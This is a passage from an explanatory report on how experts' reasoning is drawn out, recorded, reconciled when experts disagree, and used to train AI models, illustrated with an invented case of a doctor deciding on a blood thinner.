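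Cho's team also tried general teaching tips from the websites of a college and a university. These scored about as well overall as the free-form guide, but 0.40 and 0.60 points lower on usefulness. That gap is the paper's best evidence that GPT-4o had picked up something specific to teaching mathematics.

These results depend heavily on the scoring, most of which GPT-4o did. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of the replies, and GPT-4o's overall scores correlated well with theirs (0.71), but less well for usefulness (0.54). In the first study, GPT-4o scored the teachers' replies only 0.04 points higher than the ones it had written without a guide. Wang's human raters, however, scored the teachers' replies twice as high as those of GPT-4 without a guide. The two papers used different models and defined usefulness differently, but GPT-4o's scores may not reflect everything people valued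 in the teachers' replies.

The paper's title therefore overstates the results. GPT-4o did better than one guide, based on interviews with a few teachers, in a test that rewarded warmth. Nobody measured whether pupils learned more. The guides only went into GPT-4o's instructions and nobody fine-tuned a model, so the experiments don't show whether training on inferred reasoning would work.

### What better questions can recover

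A good part of the problem is poor questioning. In the cricothyrotomy study, surgeons who were prompted supplied about 40% of the steps they had left out, and colleagues could describe the rest. In the tutoring study, the clearest advantage of GPT-4o's guide was advice that the teachers had already given in another form, so the study does not show that they were unable to explain what they did. If Ericsson and Simon are right, better questions would also lead experts to give fewer false reasons, especially when the questions are about a particular case and the expert is still deciding it.

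The part that experts can't put into words is harder to measure. It probably consists more of fine judgements within a step than of missing steps. Sullivan's list includes deciding how hard to push during a colonoscopy. A surgeon can easily mention that decision, but a trainee who reads about it still won't know how hard is too hard. Likewise, the doctor can name the man's falls as a reason for caution but may be unable to say how unsteady a patient must be before the drug becomes a mistake. Asking more questions may not produce a usable answer, but the doctor's decisions on 50 patients of varying steadiness would give a fair idea of the threshold.

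## How is an expert's reasoning drawn out and recorded?

An expert can write out their reasoning, say it aloud while working, or explain it afterwards to someone who asks questions. Developers can also collect it indirectly, from the expert's ratings, corrections and everyday records. Researchers have mostly judged records of reasoning by how complete or natural they look, and have rarely trained models on them to find out which kind works best.

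Seven methods cover most of what developers do. The times are rough, because few studies report them.

| Method | What the expert does | Expert's time for one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Written solution | Writes out the decision and the reasons, alone | Ten minutes to several hours |
| Thinking aloud | Says whatever comes to mind while deciding | As long as the decision takes |
| Interview about a past decision | Goes back over one real case with an interviewer | 60 to 90 minutes |
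| Dialogue with a trained questioner | Explains a decision to someone who challenges the steps | About ten minutes for a short judgement |
| Ratings with comments | Scores separate aspects of a case and says why | A few minutes |
| Corrections to a draft | Edits a model's answer until it is acceptable | Minutes to an hour or more |
| Logs of ordinary work | Nothing extra | None |

Suppose the doctor decides not to prescribe a blood thinner yet for the man who falls. Four invented records of that decision, each made with a different method, show which parts of the doctor's reasoning each method keeps.

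### Writing alone and thinking aloud

A written solution needs no interviewer and hardly any editing. The doctor might write:

> The patient is 83 and has atrial fibrillation, so his risk of stroke is high. But he falls often and takes ibuprofen, and both make a serious bleed more likely. I would stop the ibuprofen, refer him for help with his balance, and reconsider the blood thinner in six weeks.

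A doctor's written account of a decision may leave out how unsteadily the patient got up from his chair, or that the doctor nearly decided the other way, even if most colleagues would find the account clear. Zou and Xu argue that experienced writers delete such false starts by habit because they are used to readers who want a clean conclusion.

Thinking aloud catches more of this, because the doctor speaks before there is a conclusion to tidy up:

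> He's eighty-three and has atrial fibrillation, so I'm inclined to treat. His kidneys are fine. The ibuprofen has to stop. He needed both arms to get out of that chair, and I don't like that. If he goes down tonight and hits his head... No, not today. His balance comes first.

This record includes the chair, the change of mind and the order of events, but little explanation. A reader can't tell why the chair outweighed the risk of stroke, or how steady the man would have to be for the doctor to treat him. The record also leaves out anything the doctor reacted to without noticing. The surgeons in Sullivan's study thought aloud while they taught, yet described fewer than half of their decisions.

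A doctor can hardly think aloud in front of the patient, so simulated cases are often more practical. Cervera's proposal for energy workers includes sessions in which experts think aloud about real or simulated faults. Cervera argues that these sessions bring out diagnostic steps an interview would miss, but hasn't yet tested this.

### Going back over a real case

If nobody can interrupt the work, an interviewer can ask about it later. The best-known way is the critical decision method, which Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor published in 1989. The expert recounts one real incident. The interviewer then goes back through it and asks, at each decision, what the expert noticed, what they took it to mean and what else they considered. The record is a timeline of the incident with the expert's reasons attached. Keeping to one incident should help prevent the vague, typical-case answers that Ericsson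 and Simon warned about, but the expert may still fill gaps in memory with reasons that merely sound right.

Interviewers often choose memorable cases because people recall them in more detail. *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025) used this approach with instructors who had changed their courses because students were using AI. The interviewers asked the instructors about their most memorable changes, including failures, and discussed actual assignments and exam questions with them. An interviewer could similarly discuss the man's notes and test results with the doctor. But memorable cases tend to be unusual, so a set of them may teach a model little about routine decisions.

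In a related method, experts break down a typical task instead of recalling an incident. In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), software engineers divided tasks such as debugging into steps, discussed which parts depended on experience and worked through a simulated problem. The paper reports that this revealed strategies that interviews alone often miss.

Some expertise is much easier to draw out. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (2026) describes separate 60- to 90-minute interviews with two experts in data visualization. They stated their rules so clearly that the researchers could write them directly as program code. Choosing a suitable chart is probably easier to reduce to rules than judging when something is too unsteady.

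### The BC Protocol

Zou and Xu designed the BC Protocol specifically to produce training data. B and C stand for their first names, Bo and Chao. B is the questioner, whom they call a knowledge engineer, and C is the expert, in this case on narrative fiction. The two discuss one of C's judgements as equals, because an expert may become defensive if they feel examined or start to perform if they feel admired.

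Zou and Xu put most of their effort into choosing the right pair and give B no script, because they think drawing out tacit knowledge is itself a skill that nobody can fully write down. Both people must care more about the truth than about looking clever, and B must be quick to notice when a plausible explanation skips a step. B should also know enough to follow C, but not so much that they share unspoken assumptions, because a complete outsider asks questions that are too broad and a close colleague doesn't notice what is missing. Zou and Xu think B needs the most background in fields such as fiction and design, less in medicine, law and finance, and least in physics and engineering.

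B's most powerful tool is the counterfactual question, which changes something C has assumed but not said. For example, B could ask the doctor "What if his daughter lived with him?", because the doctor hasn't mentioned that the patient lives alone. "What if he didn't fall?" would be of little use, because the doctor has already given the falls as a reason. B asks at a natural pause, at most once per stretch of reasoning, and only about a claim that the conclusion depends on. B can also deliberately suggest a wrong answer so that C has to correct it.

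After editing, the record of this conversation might read:

> My first thought was to treat him, because his risk of stroke is high. I stopped when I saw him get up from the chair. He needed both arms and still swayed. If he'd stood up easily, I would have started the drug today, even with all those falls in his notes. Actually, that's not quite right. I might also have started it if someone lived with him. If he bleeds into his head at night, nobody will find him until morning.

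This record includes two conditions under which the doctor would have decided differently, neither of which appears in the earlier records. The method also risks recording a good reason that played no part in the decision, because the doctor may not have thought about who lived with the man until B asked.

In Zou and Xu's method, B rather than C decides when to end the conversation, because the more obvious a judgement feels to experts, the sooner they will think they have explained it. B stops when nothing C has said prompts another question and further questions would only lead C to invent justifications. The conversation has no fixed length, so the quality of the record depends heavily on B's timing. Zou and Xu acknowledge that nobody can assess this from the number or length of the samples.

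The conversation has to be spoken, mainly because people edit themselves less when they talk. The interviewer can also hear where the expert sounds unsure and ask about it. Afterwards, someone transcribes the recording, including hesitations, divides it into separate judgements and discards those with gaps in the reasoning. They then remove small talk and routine follow-up questions and turn the rest into continuous paragraphs, keeping the expert's doubts and corrections.

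Zou and Xu state that an hour of conversation yields 10 to 20 samples ready for training. Their own 20 samples took about three hours of two people's time, or roughly seven samples an hour. They also report an average of nine minutes per sample including editing, but the conversation alone took about nine minutes per sample.

In the comparison with Xu's solo writing described earlier, the judge models came from three different companies and scored each sample from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced it:

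| Quality | Dialogue | Solo writing | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the reasoning | 4.80 | 1.30 | Yes |
| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 | Yes |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 | No |
| Unstated assumptions made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 | No |
| Key claims tested with counterfactuals | 1.50 | 1.20 | No |

The judges' instructions defined naturalness as signs of trial and error, hesitation and self-correction. The editing deliberately preserves these, so the dialogues were almost certain to score higher on naturalness. The scores for completeness and unstated assumptions are a better guide to whether B drew out missing reasoning, and neither shows a clear benefit. Even the dialogues scored only 1.50 for counterfactuals, the method's most distinctive feature. Zou and Xu suggest that a trained questioner would do better, since neither of them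 had practised this kind of questioning, but they haven't tested this.

Solo writing had the higher information density, which Zou and Xu attribute to experts packing several judgements into one technical term. They think this makes the text less useful for teaching a model to reason. That is plausible, but the experiment assessed only the text, and testing the claim would require training models on both kinds of text.

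The experiment also involved only one pair of people, who were testing their own invention in one field. Agreement among the judges was close to zero on four of the five qualities. For naturalness and information density, Zou and Xu attribute this to how little the scores varied within each group. That would explain it only if they calculated agreement for each group separately, because judges who consistently gave one group about 5 and the other about 1 would show strong agreement across all 40 samples.

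### Ratings, corrections and logs

Conversations are hard to compare with one another. Ratings on fixed scales are much easier to compare, and they take the expert only a few minutes:

| Factor | Weight in the decision (0–10) | Doctor's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of stroke | 8 | Age, atrial fibrillation |
| Risk of bleeding | 9 | Very unsteady today |
| Kidneys | 1 | Results fine |
| Other drugs | 3 | Ibuprofen, but he can stop it |
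| Patient's wishes | 5 | Fears a stroke most, but willing to wait |

> Decision: wait six weeks. Confidence: 60%.

Only this record includes the man's wishes, because the form has a question about them. If a second doctor filled in the same form, a developer would immediately see where the two doctors' answers differ. But the form doesn't record how the factors combine, and it has no place for the fact that he lives alone.

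A badly designed form can also distort an expert's judgement. Drawing on interviews and accounts from people in the industry, Zou and Xu describe projects in which annotators had to describe every fictional character with one of 20 to 30 labels, such as "scheming". When no label fitted, they had to choose between describing the character accurately and following the rules.

Companies already sell ratings of this kind. Forum AI's *Expert-in-the-Loop* describes experts who label news stories separately for bias, missing context, editorial significance and source credibility, and explain how they reached each judgement. The company says, without giving supporting figures, that judgements about bias apply across a broad subject such as global conflicts, while judgements about editorial significance apply only to a narrower one such as the war in Ukraine. If so, a developer would need many more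 ratings for some qualities than for others.

Correcting a model's draft is often quicker than writing from scratch. If the draft recommends starting the blood thinner today, the doctor changes the recommendation and adds a sentence about the man's balance. Comparing the two versions shows what the doctor objected to, but not why, unless the doctor adds a comment. The doctor may also leave in reasoning that is merely acceptable, so the final text is partly the model's. The maths-tutoring data described earlier are similar, except that the teachers wrote their own replies to each pupil instead of editing the novice's. With both replies, GPT-4o could identify what the teachers did differently.

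Corrections can also build up during normal work. *Nurture-First Agent Development* (2026) describes an AI agent for researching US shares that took part in daily discussions of markets and company earnings. Over 12 weeks, the developers periodically condensed the conversations into general frameworks and documented examples. The number of times the agent drew on past cases rose from 2 to 15, but that doesn't show that its analysis improved.

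Logs of ordinary work take none of the expert's time and contain real decisions, but most people keep records for purposes other than teaching. The man's file might record only that the doctor discussed a blood thinner and didn't start one. *Multi-Agent Intelligence for Multidisciplinary Decision-Making in Gastrointestinal Oncology* (2025) faced this problem with cancer cases discussed by several specialists. Hospitals usually require a record of the team's conclusion but not of each specialist's reasoning.

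One remedy is to start from the logs and ask about the gaps. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a report by a Shanghai company and Tongji University, describes a system that organizes work records and interviews under six headings: context, cues, judgement, action, boundaries and outcome. If something important is missing, the collector looks for it or asks the practitioner. For the doctor, the cue would be the man's unsteadiness, and a boundary would be that the decision no longer applies once his balance improves. The system also separates what a practitioner saw from what they inferred, and the practitioner's own reasons from explanations that a model added. It keeps failed attempts because they show what made someone change their approach.

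The company tested this with material from 20 practitioners. On 177 professional questions, an AI agent scored 70.63 without the material, 79.75 when it could search the original documents and 89.58 with the organized version. These scores come from the company's own platform. The organized version also included step-by-step procedures, so it is hard to tell how much the six headings contributed. The agent looked things up in the records, and nobody trained a model on them.

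### When a language model asks the questions

A language model could interview thousands of experts at once, whereas a human interviewer can talk to only one at a time. Several groups have built such AI interviewers. So far they have mostly measured how well the interviews run, and have seldom checked whether the answers reveal how the person makes decisions.

One of the most thorough evaluations comes from Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*. They score an interview by

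$$U = \alpha C + \gamma E - \beta L$$

where $C$ is how well it covers the planned topics, $E$ is how many relevant but unplanned topics it explores and $L$ is a penalty for length. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on what the researchers want. Every two turns, the system simulates how the next few exchanges might go under different lines of questioning and favours the one with the best expected score. With 200 simulated interviewees, it achieved 97.7% coverage of 48 planned subtopics, compared with 93.0% for the best alternative.

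The researchers then recruited 70 workers from seven professions. Half talked to SparkMe and half to a rival system, for up to 45 minutes. The participants and other people in their occupations rated SparkMe's interviews as better and more adaptive. But the interviews covered how people use AI at work, which is much easier to describe than how they make difficult professional judgements.

Simulated interviewees are a particularly weak test of whether a model can draw out tacit knowledge because, unlike real experts, they can put everything they know into words. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) reports that a model recovered 94.9% of the information scattered among simulated employees.

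Real people are harder to interview, even when they have the answers in front of them. In *LLMREI* (2025), a chatbot interviewed people playing clients who wanted new software. The researchers had specified the clients' requirements in advance, and the chatbot found up to 61% of them in full and another 13% in part. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) cites a study in which six models tended to open with generic questions and often missed requirements that clients had left implicit. An interviewer of experts would need to be good at finding such implicit information.

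Other studies offer only indirect evidence. Adeseye (2026), in *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs*, reports that a model interviewing 246 people asked more complex questions of those with more expertise (a correlation of 0.79). The participants were satisfied, but people can be satisfied with an interview that misses a lot. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) used a model interviewer in two studies and explicitly leaves open whether it matches a human one. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) shows how researchers might check this. The researchers gave a model the interviewees' answers from old transcripts and compared what it chose to ask next with what the human expert had asked at the same point. The founder of the interview method also reviewed transcripts and corrected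 the model's approach.

A model can also point out apparent contradictions in what an expert says they accept and reject, as in Allen's *Elenchus* (2026). Suppose the doctor says that falls alone are no reason to withhold a blood thinner, but has just withheld one from a man who falls. The doctor can withdraw one of the claims, refine it (perhaps what matters is how unsteady the man is now) or deny that they conflict. Only contradictions that the expert accepts go into the record, so a bad objection only wastes a little time, but any contradiction the model misses stays hidden. Allen demonstrated the system in a single session on the design of a data standard, where it raised issues that matched the designers' documented decisions.

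In the most demanding test of a model interviewer, its interviews did not help to predict what people would decide. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The adults then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers from the transcripts. It was right 40.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the person and 40.7% for always guessing the most common answer. Follow-up questions tailored to each person did no better than a fixed set.

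The main problem was what the interviews covered. Su and colleagues had another model examine 453 of the wrong predictions, and in 85% of them it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. People had described their values and habits in general terms, which helped GPT-5 guess their personality type but not what they would do when two of those values conflicted.

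The people interviewed weren't professionals discussing their work, and the interviewer asked about their lives in general, so an interview with a doctor about real patients might well do better. Su and colleagues recommend asking about past behaviour and using short scenarios that closely resemble the decisions to be predicted. Their fixed questions partly followed this advice, asking for things like a forced compromise or a time the person broke a rule, but didn't help. They conclude that the questions need to resemble those decisions more closely. For the doctor, that would mean asking about particular patients who fall, rather than about how to balance risks in general.

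## What if the experts disagree, or are wrong?

Two experts can explain their reasoning well and still reach opposite decisions. Suppose one doctor would prescribe a blood thinner today for the man who falls, and another would wait. How a developer should handle the two records depends on why the doctors disagree.

One of the experts may have made a slip, such as misreading the patient's kidney results. They may have read the question differently, with one answering whether he should ever take the drug and the other whether he should start today. They may have different values, so that one thinks a serious bleed is as bad as a stroke and the other thinks it is half as bad. Or they may have made different but reasonable guesses about something nobody knows, such as how much his falls add to his risk of bleeding.

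Discussion removes most slips and misreadings, because a colleague only has to point to the kidney results or ask which question the other doctor was answering. It can reveal a difference in values but not resolve it. When the facts are uncertain, the doctors can pool what they know. If they then keep talking until they agree on a figure, they will sound surer than the evidence allows, and so will a model trained on their answer.

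When experts disagree, most training data don't record whether someone made an error or the experts reasoned in different but defensible ways. *The Judgment Paradox* (Phan, 2026) puts experts' agreement on preference tasks at roughly 63%, and nobody knows how much of the other 37% is error.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

In one of the most careful attempts to find out why experts disagree, Cooper and colleagues built a dataset called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) for conceptual questions in philosophy and similar fields. Each item contains a position, a critique of it, and experts' ratings of the critique.

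The team rates critiques because people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on how well an objection works. For example, philosophers still disagree about utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce. But if Alice defends it only for cases with finite well-being, its supporters and opponents can both see that an objection about infinite well-being doesn't apply to her argument.

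Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

- centrality: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false
- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims
- correctness: how much of what the critique says is true
- clarity: whether a careful reader can pin down what it means
- dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing to the argument
- single issue: whether it keeps to one objection
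- overall: how good the critique is, all things considered.

Multiplying centrality by strength gives an estimate of how much of the position the critique refutes. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would make Z true. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. Without X, this falls to 50%, a loss of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique only half refutes X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about 0.17. Raters often can't decide whether a critique is a strong attack on a minor claim or a weak attack on a major one, so the team compares only the product of the two scores.

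One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Three raters gave overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 to a critique that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise is only a report of what she believes, and anyone can report a moral belief without sharing it. They gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to a critique of the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. If they are, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is itself a moral claim.

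Both critiques conclude that the argument fails, so a label that recorded only the conclusion would be the same for both. Claude Opus 4, a leading model at the time of the 2025 tests, gave the bad critique a score of 0.9.

### How far the raters agreed

The first version of LMCA had 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but five of the critiques, supplying nearly two-thirds of the ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. The dataset therefore mainly records one person's judgement, with other people's ratings as a check.

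Raters score each critique without seeing anyone else's scores, spending about 5 to 15 minutes on a short one. When two raters' scores differ widely, they discuss the difference. A rater who has overlooked something can add a new rating with a note explaining the change, and the original stays in the data. Cooper also reviewed the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest judge models.

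The team tested this process on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, where they were told to change a score only for a reason to do with the critique, not just because others disagreed. The team measured disagreement as a weighted average of the differences between scores, where 0 means identical ratings. Individual raters were between 0.08 and 0.13 away from the group's final average before the discussion, and between 0.06 and 0.07 away afterwards.

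Some of this improvement needed no discussion. When Cooper double-checked her ratings before the meetings, her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also consult the judge models' ratings, but felt that they helped much less than looking again. Rereading takes far less time than a meeting, so it seems worth trying first.

Most large disagreements came from different readings of the position or critique, or different views of how much detail a critique needs. Large gaps in correctness ratings often arose because someone had misjudged by eye what share of the statements were true, and these were easy to resolve. The group narrowed nearly all large disagreements to within 0.3, including one over a critique whose conclusion some raters accepted and others rejected.

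Three large disagreements remained. In one, raters found each other's interpretations implausible. Another depended on raters' intuitions about whether someone born without legs is any freer to walk than someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Overall scores for that critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. The third was about a critique of a proposal to force ethnic mixing in housing. The critique appealed to people's right to choose where they live, and raters disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have considered that right. Their scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

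These results support the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. However, the four main raters all helped write the paper, and they acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. People with similar training may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

### When experience makes an expert

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had very different views of expert intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting flawed judgements, while Klein, co-inventor of the critical decision method, had studied how people such as fire commanders make good ones. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues to the right answer and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues.

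Nurses who care for very sick newborns can meet both conditions. In one study, nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they couldn't say how. Interviewers who went through specific cases with them found a range of cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Experience helps much less where either condition fails. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the professionals had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case. Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, published in 2005, found that experts made long-term forecasts no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Kahneman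 and Klein concluded that such forecasting is impossible because large historical developments are too complex.

The professionals' record is poor partly because people often judge the same case differently on different occasions. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, and fitted a formula to each clinician's diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. An AI model trained on an expert's verdicts can similarly learn the expert's usual way of deciding without the random errors, but it will still learn any mistake the expert makes consistently.

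Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which gave patients the disease.

The two conditions apply to particular tasks rather than whole professions. A 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein discuss found that nurses, physicians and auditors were skilled at some parts of their work and poor at others. A doctor who has watched hundreds of patients stand up, and later heard which of them fell, can probably judge how unsteady a new patient is. The same doctor will rarely learn whether a blood thinner would have prevented a particular stroke. Teachers find out quickly whether a pupil has followed an explanation, but seldom learn what the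 pupil remembers a year later. The high-school teachers who misjudged which algebra problems were hard show that daily contact with pupils isn't always enough for good judgment.

Share recommendations meet both conditions poorly. If public information reliably predicted a share's performance, the share's price would already reflect it. The analyst also has to wait years for a result, which is then ambiguous. Alignment researchers who judge whether a safety method will work on far more capable models have no feedback yet, and they can't be sure that patterns in today's models will continue.

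You can't tell from an expert's confidence whether the conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein note that people are often confident because their evidence is consistent, even when it is poor.

### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Developers can test experts instead of relying on their confidence or reputation. The best-known method is the "classical model", which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s and analysts have since used on problems such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. Alongside the question of interest, the analyst asks "seed questions" from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true answer should have a 5% chance of being below the low figure, 50% below the middle one and 95% below the high one.

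The three figures divide the possible answers into four bands. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert would find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in them. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how to compare these expected shares, $p_l$, with the actual shares, $s_l$, over $M$ seed questions:

$$2M \sum_{l=1}^{4} s_l \ln \frac{s_l}{p_l}$$

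The result is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. A score below 0.05 suggests that the expert's ranges are unreliable.

An expert could score quite well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off.

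Suppose three doctors answer ten seed questions, such as how many patients in an unpublished trial had a serious bleed. The results are invented, and the cut-off is 0.05:

| Doctor | True answers in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 79% |
| B | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 21% |
| C | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.01 | 1.9 | Below cut-off | 0% |

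Doctor C gives the most precise answers, but half of the true values fall outside C's ranges. Doctor B's ranges always contain the true value but are too wide to be very useful.

The analyst then asks how many extra serious bleeds a year the drug would cause among 100 men who fall like this one. Doctor A's middle figure is 4, with a range of 2 to 7. Doctor B's is 3, with a range of 1 to 10, and Doctor C's is 1, with a range of 0.5 to 1.5. Combining the full distributions using the performance weights gives a middle estimate of about 3.9 bleeds, compared with 2.5 if all three doctors count equally. In the earlier example, the drug prevented 3 strokes. For a man who considers a bleed exactly as bad as a stroke, the equal weights therefore favor taking the drug, while the performance weights favor refusing it.

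Overconfident experts like Doctor C are common. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies with 530 experts, about three-quarters of whom scored below 0.05 on calibration. Cooke and colleagues set performance weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

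They also checked whether some experts might have been lucky. For each of the 49 studies, they randomly shuffled the answers among the experts 1,000 times. In 20 studies, the real panel's average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce this in two or three studies.

Asking experts for ranges helps even without performance weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their middle figures was 533, but combining their full distributions gave a middle estimate close to 200, whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance. Across all the studies, averaging the middle figures typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance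 weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the ranges, which doesn't require seed questions.

The weights can be fragile. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges for ten questions. One also got four middle figures exactly right, and scored 0.39 instead of 0.83 because of how the method counts exact hits. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such differences and recommend at least 15 seed questions. In an ice sheet study with 16 seed questions, Cooke's team found that each of seven experts could go from no weight to all of it, depending on which three questions the team left out.

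A more basic objection is that doing well on seed questions may not predict doing well on the question of interest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* acknowledges that researchers can rarely test this directly. The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe doubted that anyone could measure expertise well enough for unequal weights to help much. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), pointing to extensive public data they hadn't used. Bolger and Rowe responded in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could settle the matter.

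More recent evidence partly supports the idea. König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026), in *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms*, found that most features of the algorithms for combining forecasts did not predict their accuracy. The main exception was using past outcomes, usually to measure earlier errors, which predicted greater accuracy in politics and climate.

The classical model is useful for training data only in domains where some questions, called seed questions, have known answers. It can identify which doctors estimate bleeding risks well, but not which of them are right about how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke. Much of philosophy has no suitable seed questions.

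### Training on a split panel

Suppose five doctors review the man's case, and three would wait while two would prescribe the drug today. A developer could train the AI on the majority's answer, one trusted doctor's answer, the answer the five agree on after discussion, or the three-to-two split.

Using the majority answer takes little effort and works well if the two doctors in the minority misread the notes. But if those two are more worried about strokes, the model learns to be certain about a question on which doctors disagree. A vote of 3 to 2 also produces the same label as a vote of 5 to 0.

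Relying on one trusted expert gives the model a consistent standard, which is useful when a field has several defensible ones. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) does this when testing models on LMCA, comparing their scores with a single reference rater's. Epoch AI instead reports how well models' overall scores correlate with the average of the experts' scores. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, LMCA's creators expect even an ideal model to reach a correlation of only about 0.85. A single expert's blind spots are hard to detect unless other people rate at least some of the same cases, as they did for LMCA.

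Discussion is the best way to correct slips and misreadings, but it takes a lot of time. The LMCA meetings took at least 30 hours of raters' time for 52 critiques, or more than half an hour per critique, on top of the original ratings. Discussion can also hide real disagreement if junior doctors defer to senior ones, so the instruction to change a score only for a good reason is important.

Keeping the split preserves that disagreement. If $q$ is the probability that the model assigns to "wait", training on all five votes minimizes

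$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1 - q)$$

which is lowest when $q$ is 0.6. Training on the majority label minimizes $-\ln q$ and pushes $q$ towards 1. But five votes are only a rough guide to what the profession thinks. If doctors were evenly divided, a random panel of five would still be unanimous one time in 16. The split also includes any slips, so a model could learn to express doubt just because someone misread the kidney results.

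Phan proposes keeping each expert's reasons and confidence as well as the vote, and having the experts review one another's reasoning anonymously. The developer would then fine-tune the model on answers that convey how much the experts disagree and why. Phan prefers this to reinforcement learning, which in his view tends to make a model's uncertainty less well calibrated, but he hasn't tested the proposal.

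A developer could also combine these approaches. The doctors would first recheck their work and discuss the case, to remove slips and misreadings. The developer would record any remaining disagreement, keeping estimates of fact separate from values. A model trained on such records could tell the man that doctors disagree about how many extra bleeds to expect, and ask him whether he fears a bleed or a stroke more.

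## Why do models learn poorly from reasoning that people write?

Training a model on careful, correct reasoning from experts can make it worse. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, presented at a workshop at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. They trained the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, on solutions to 50 competition problems written either by people or by other models.

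The best solutions came from an early version of QwQ, a reasoning model, which writes out a long trace before it answers. After training on just 20 of QwQ's traces, the base model solved 17.1% of 256 recent contest problems on a single attempt. A specialised mathematics model more than twice its size solved 11.7%.

The human solutions came from volunteers who had once competed in such contests. The researchers asked them to record their thinking in great detail, and then revised the solutions three times. They first added headings such as "But wait..." to mark obstacles, then worked through simple special cases, and finally put the steps in the order a solver might discover them, because people tend to write the conclusion before its support. They also had a language model edit the last version.

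| Training data | Examples | Right on one attempt | Most common of 64 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ traces | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Human solutions, first version | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human solutions, fourth version | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Fourth version, after the better of two model edits | 50 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Solutions by a non-reasoning model | 2,499 | 12.3% | 14.8% |

In the last column, the human solutions do about as well as those from the non-reasoning model. Training on human text seems to have hurt the model's consistency more than its knowledge. Du and colleagues suspect this was partly because several people wrote the solutions, each in their own style. If so, a larger set of solutions by one author might work better.

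### Skipped steps and unfamiliar wording

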